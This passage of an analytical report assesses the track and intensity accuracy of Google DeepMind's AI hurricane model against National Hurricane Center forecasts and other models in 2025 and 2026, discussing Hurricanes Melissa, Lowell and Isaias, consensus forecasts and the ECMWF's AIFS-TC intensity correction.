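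Intensity was exceptionally difficult to forecast in the Atlantic season. Storms there underwent rapid intensification 23 times, and such cases made up about 10% of all forecasts. The baseline's errors were 65% above their previous five-year average at a lead time of four days and 90% above it at five days. This helps explain why WN-C's three-day intensity error across the two basins was about 14 kt, higher than the 11 kt in Google DeepMind's chart.

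### Early comparisons with the American model

Before the NHC's report came out, much of the publicity compared WN-C with GFS. Gizmodo (2025) described two preliminary charts by Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, which showed track and intensity errors for all 13 of the season's named Atlantic storms. Gizmodo concluded that it might be time to start phasing out physics-based models.

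In the NHC's final figures for that year, GFS had a five-day Atlantic track error of 671 km, more than twice WN-C's 321 km. HRES, which is also a physics-based model, had an error of 323 km, so GFS's poor season is weak evidence against physics-based models in general.

In Franklin's preliminary scores, WN-C was also the top model for both track and intensity in both basins, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The NHC's final report confirms this for track, but not for East Pacific intensity beyond two days.

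### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa was one of three Category 5 hurricanes in the Atlantic in 2025. The NHC issued its first advisory on the storm on 21 October. In a presentation on the season, NOAA called the track forecast very challenging because the models disagreed widely, the steering currents were weak and it was unclear how quickly the storm would develop. When steering currents are weak, a small error in predicting them can send the forecast storm in quite a different direction. The pace of development also matters because higher-level winds steer strong storms more than weak ones.

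At 15:00 UTC on 24 October, when Melissa was still a tropical storm, the NHC forecast that it would cross western Jamaica as a major hurricane four days later. Melissa came ashore in Jamaica on 28 October, and the forecast position was off by only 11 nautical miles (20 km).

Google DeepMind credits WN-C with predicting both the rapid intensification and the landfall, but doesn't say when the model first predicted either, or how strong a storm it forecast. NOAA's scores for the whole storm support the claim about track. WN-C's track forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones or slightly better, and considerably better than those of every other individual model.

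Melissa shows that WN-C can be very useful in a difficult case, but one storm can't establish its average skill. Even an average forecaster sometimes gets a position almost exactly right. The NHC's four-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025 had an average track error of 205 km. If the errors followed a two-dimensional bell curve with that average, about one forecast in 130 would be within 20 km of the true position. The NHC evaluated 83 four-day forecasts that season, so if their errors had been independent, the chance of at least one forecast being that close would have been nearly 50%.

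Scoring all the forecasts for Melissa, instead of only the most successful one, gives only slightly better evidence of a model's accuracy. The forecasts all depended on the same weather systems over the Caribbean, so a model that predicted those systems well would have done well repeatedly. People also tend to pick storms that were forecast successfully as examples. In the same season, the NHC's track errors were much larger for Imelda and Fernand, which rarely appear in accounts of AI forecasting.

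### Adding WN-C to a consensus

Forecasters often start from a consensus forecast, which combines several models so that some of their errors cancel. The NHC's basic versions, TVCN for track and IVCN for intensity, are simple averages. A more elaborate version, HCCA, gives more weight to models that have done well in the past and adjusts for their usual biases.

Adding a new model can improve an average forecast even if that model has a small share of the weight. Suppose five models place a hurricane 120 km too far west on average, and WN-C places it 60 km too far east. With equal weights, the six-model average is (5 × 120 − 60) / 6 = 90 km too far west, which reduces the error by a quarter. If WN-C had also been too far west, by 60 km, the average would be 110 km too far west. A model therefore helps most when it is accurate and its errors differ from the other models' errors.

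Alet and colleagues tested the effect of adding WN-C to TVCN and IVCN for storms from 2023 and 2024. One referee concluded that it "greatly improves their skill". The draft said that WN-C improved IVCN's intensity forecasts at all lead times up to six days, which the same referee corrected to five. Another referee asked how the team had chosen the weights, and on what data. Weights fitted to the test storms would exaggerate the gain.

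The NHC's three-day errors for 2025 suggest how much the consensus forecasts could improve. The NHC's tables list TVCN under the names of its regional versions, TVCA and TVCE.

| Forecast | Track, Atlantic (km) | Track, East Pacific (km) | Intensity, Atlantic (kt) | Intensity, East Pacific (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN-C | 123 | 84 | 14.6 | 12.9 |
| Simple consensus (TVCA, TVCE or IVCN) | 183 | 120 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
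| HCCA | 162 | 106 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| NHC official forecast | 151 | 97 | 14.6 | 10.5 |

At three days, WN-C alone forecast track far more accurately than either consensus. This is unusual, because a consensus is normally more accurate than its best member, and it suggests that an equal-weight average would give WN-C too little influence on track. For East Pacific intensity, HCCA was more accurate than WN-C at every lead time. Cangialosi and colleagues wrote that before the 2026 season the NHC would review which models to include in its consensus forecasts.

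### The 2026 season so far

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) has not yet published a verification report for 2026. Its 2025 report came out at the end of March 2026. The error database on its verification page, which it updated in July, ends with the 2025 season (National Hurricane Center, 2026). For now, the main evidence for 2026 is a set of preliminary scores that Franklin compiled for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific up to 6 September.

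Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that GDMI had the lowest track error of the publicly available guidance in Franklin's comparison, beating the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. For intensity, GDMI was roughly level with the official forecast, and HCCA was the most accurate. Franklin's figures leave out two of the strongest competing models for track, the ECMWF's physics-based and AI models. They also leave out western Pacific typhoons, which are outside the NHC's area.

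The Atlantic contributed little to these scores. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms there that season, of which only Isaias became a hurricane, in October. Franklin's September figures therefore include no Atlantic hurricanes. The eastern Pacific was much busier. Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, quotes NOAA's totals of 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, eight of them major.

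The 2026 scores may also be for a later model than WN-C, the one in the paper. Google put an update, WeatherNext 2, into operation in October 2025, and Local 10 identifies the 2026 model only as Google DeepMind. WeatherNext 2 and WN-C are nearly the same and about equally accurate, so the scores are still relevant to WN-C.

GDMI had by far the lowest track error for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in early September. But its forecasts jumped around from run to run before settling on a more easterly path, a weakness that average errors don't show. The official forecast moved east gradually, and Franklin thought the NHC had homed in on the right track sooner and with more consistent timing.

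Such jumps make forecasts harder to act on. If the 6 a.m. forecast shows a storm threatening an island, the noon forecast doesn't, and the 6 p.m. forecast does again, officials can't easily decide whether to evacuate, even if the average error is small. NHC forecasters deliberately change their forecasts slowly, accepting some loss of accuracy to avoid these jumps.

Isaias struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while Google's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes energy scores for forecasts of the storm's position from HurriLab, a weather technology company. Google's models scored best, followed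 by the AI ensembles of the ECMWF and the US weather service. The two agencies' physics-based ensembles scored much worse.

Three days ahead, Google's models predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles predicted the storm would arrive at least a day later than it did. That error could be as serious for an evacuation as getting the place wrong, because people would think they had another day to leave.

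HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, is another co-author of the Nature paper. Isaias, like Melissa, is only one storm. Lowry adds that Google's model was still ahead of the official track forecast in both the Atlantic and the Pacific in Franklin's scores for the season up to mid-October.

### The ECMWF's correction and rapid intensification

Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that the ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, also had lower track errors than the official forecast in the Atlantic and Pacific in 2025, but showed essentially no skill at forecasting intensity. The ECMWF and the University of Cambridge responded with AIFS-TC, the correction that brought AIFS's average intensity error down to about the level of WN-C's.

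Maier-Gerber and colleagues also report results for cases of rapid intensification, which the developers gave extra weight when training the correction. In the 2025 test, the correction reduced AIFS's average wind error in these cases from around 70 kt to about 23 kt. That was comparable to leading AI forecasts and close to the official forecasts, where those existed, but still about twice the average error for all storms.

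Every system, including the official forecasts, still underestimated the peak strength of some rapidly strengthening storms. For example, according to the NHC's record for 2025, the agency's largest errors for Hurricane Erick came from underestimating how much the storm would strengthen before it reached southern Mexico.

Part of this shortfall comes from how the cases are chosen. Suppose a storm has a 30% chance of reaching 130 kt and a 70% chance of staying at 80 kt. An ensemble with exactly the right probabilities has a mean of 95 kt. If the storm does intensify, the mean is 35 kt too low, even though the probabilities were right. A test that includes only storms that intensified will therefore show a low bias in almost any best-guess forecast. Better models can reduce this bias by predicting which storms will intensify, but forecasters also need the probabilities as long as some doubt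 remains.

AIFS-TC doesn't provide those probabilities yet, because its first version corrects a single forecast. The researchers have tried a prototype on the AIFS ensemble for Hurricane Fausto in July 2026, and they plan to run the system in real time. AIFS-TC also doesn't directly use satellite images or measurements of ocean heat, which could help with the hardest cases.

### The released models and WeatherNext 3

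On 6 August 2026, Google DeepMind released the code and trained parameters of three models: WeatherNext Cyclones, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 2-mini. WeatherNext 2-mini, which anyone can run in a free online notebook, appears to be the small 111 km model that the paper's supplement calls WN-C Mini.

A peer reviewer warned that keeping the code within the NHC and Google DeepMind would hold back forecasting centres in other regions. With the models public, a centre in Asia, for example, could test WN-C's forecasts of western Pacific typhoons against its own wind estimates.

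Google's newest model, WeatherNext 3, followed on 3 September. According to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), the company uses it in Search, Gemini and Maps. Rasp and colleagues' cyclone scores for it, described above under "Wind radii", are for past storms. By the time of Hurricane Lowell, Google was running WeatherNext 3 live as an experimental 64-member ensemble. A month later, HurriLab's scores for Isaias were nearly equal for all the current versions of Google's model.
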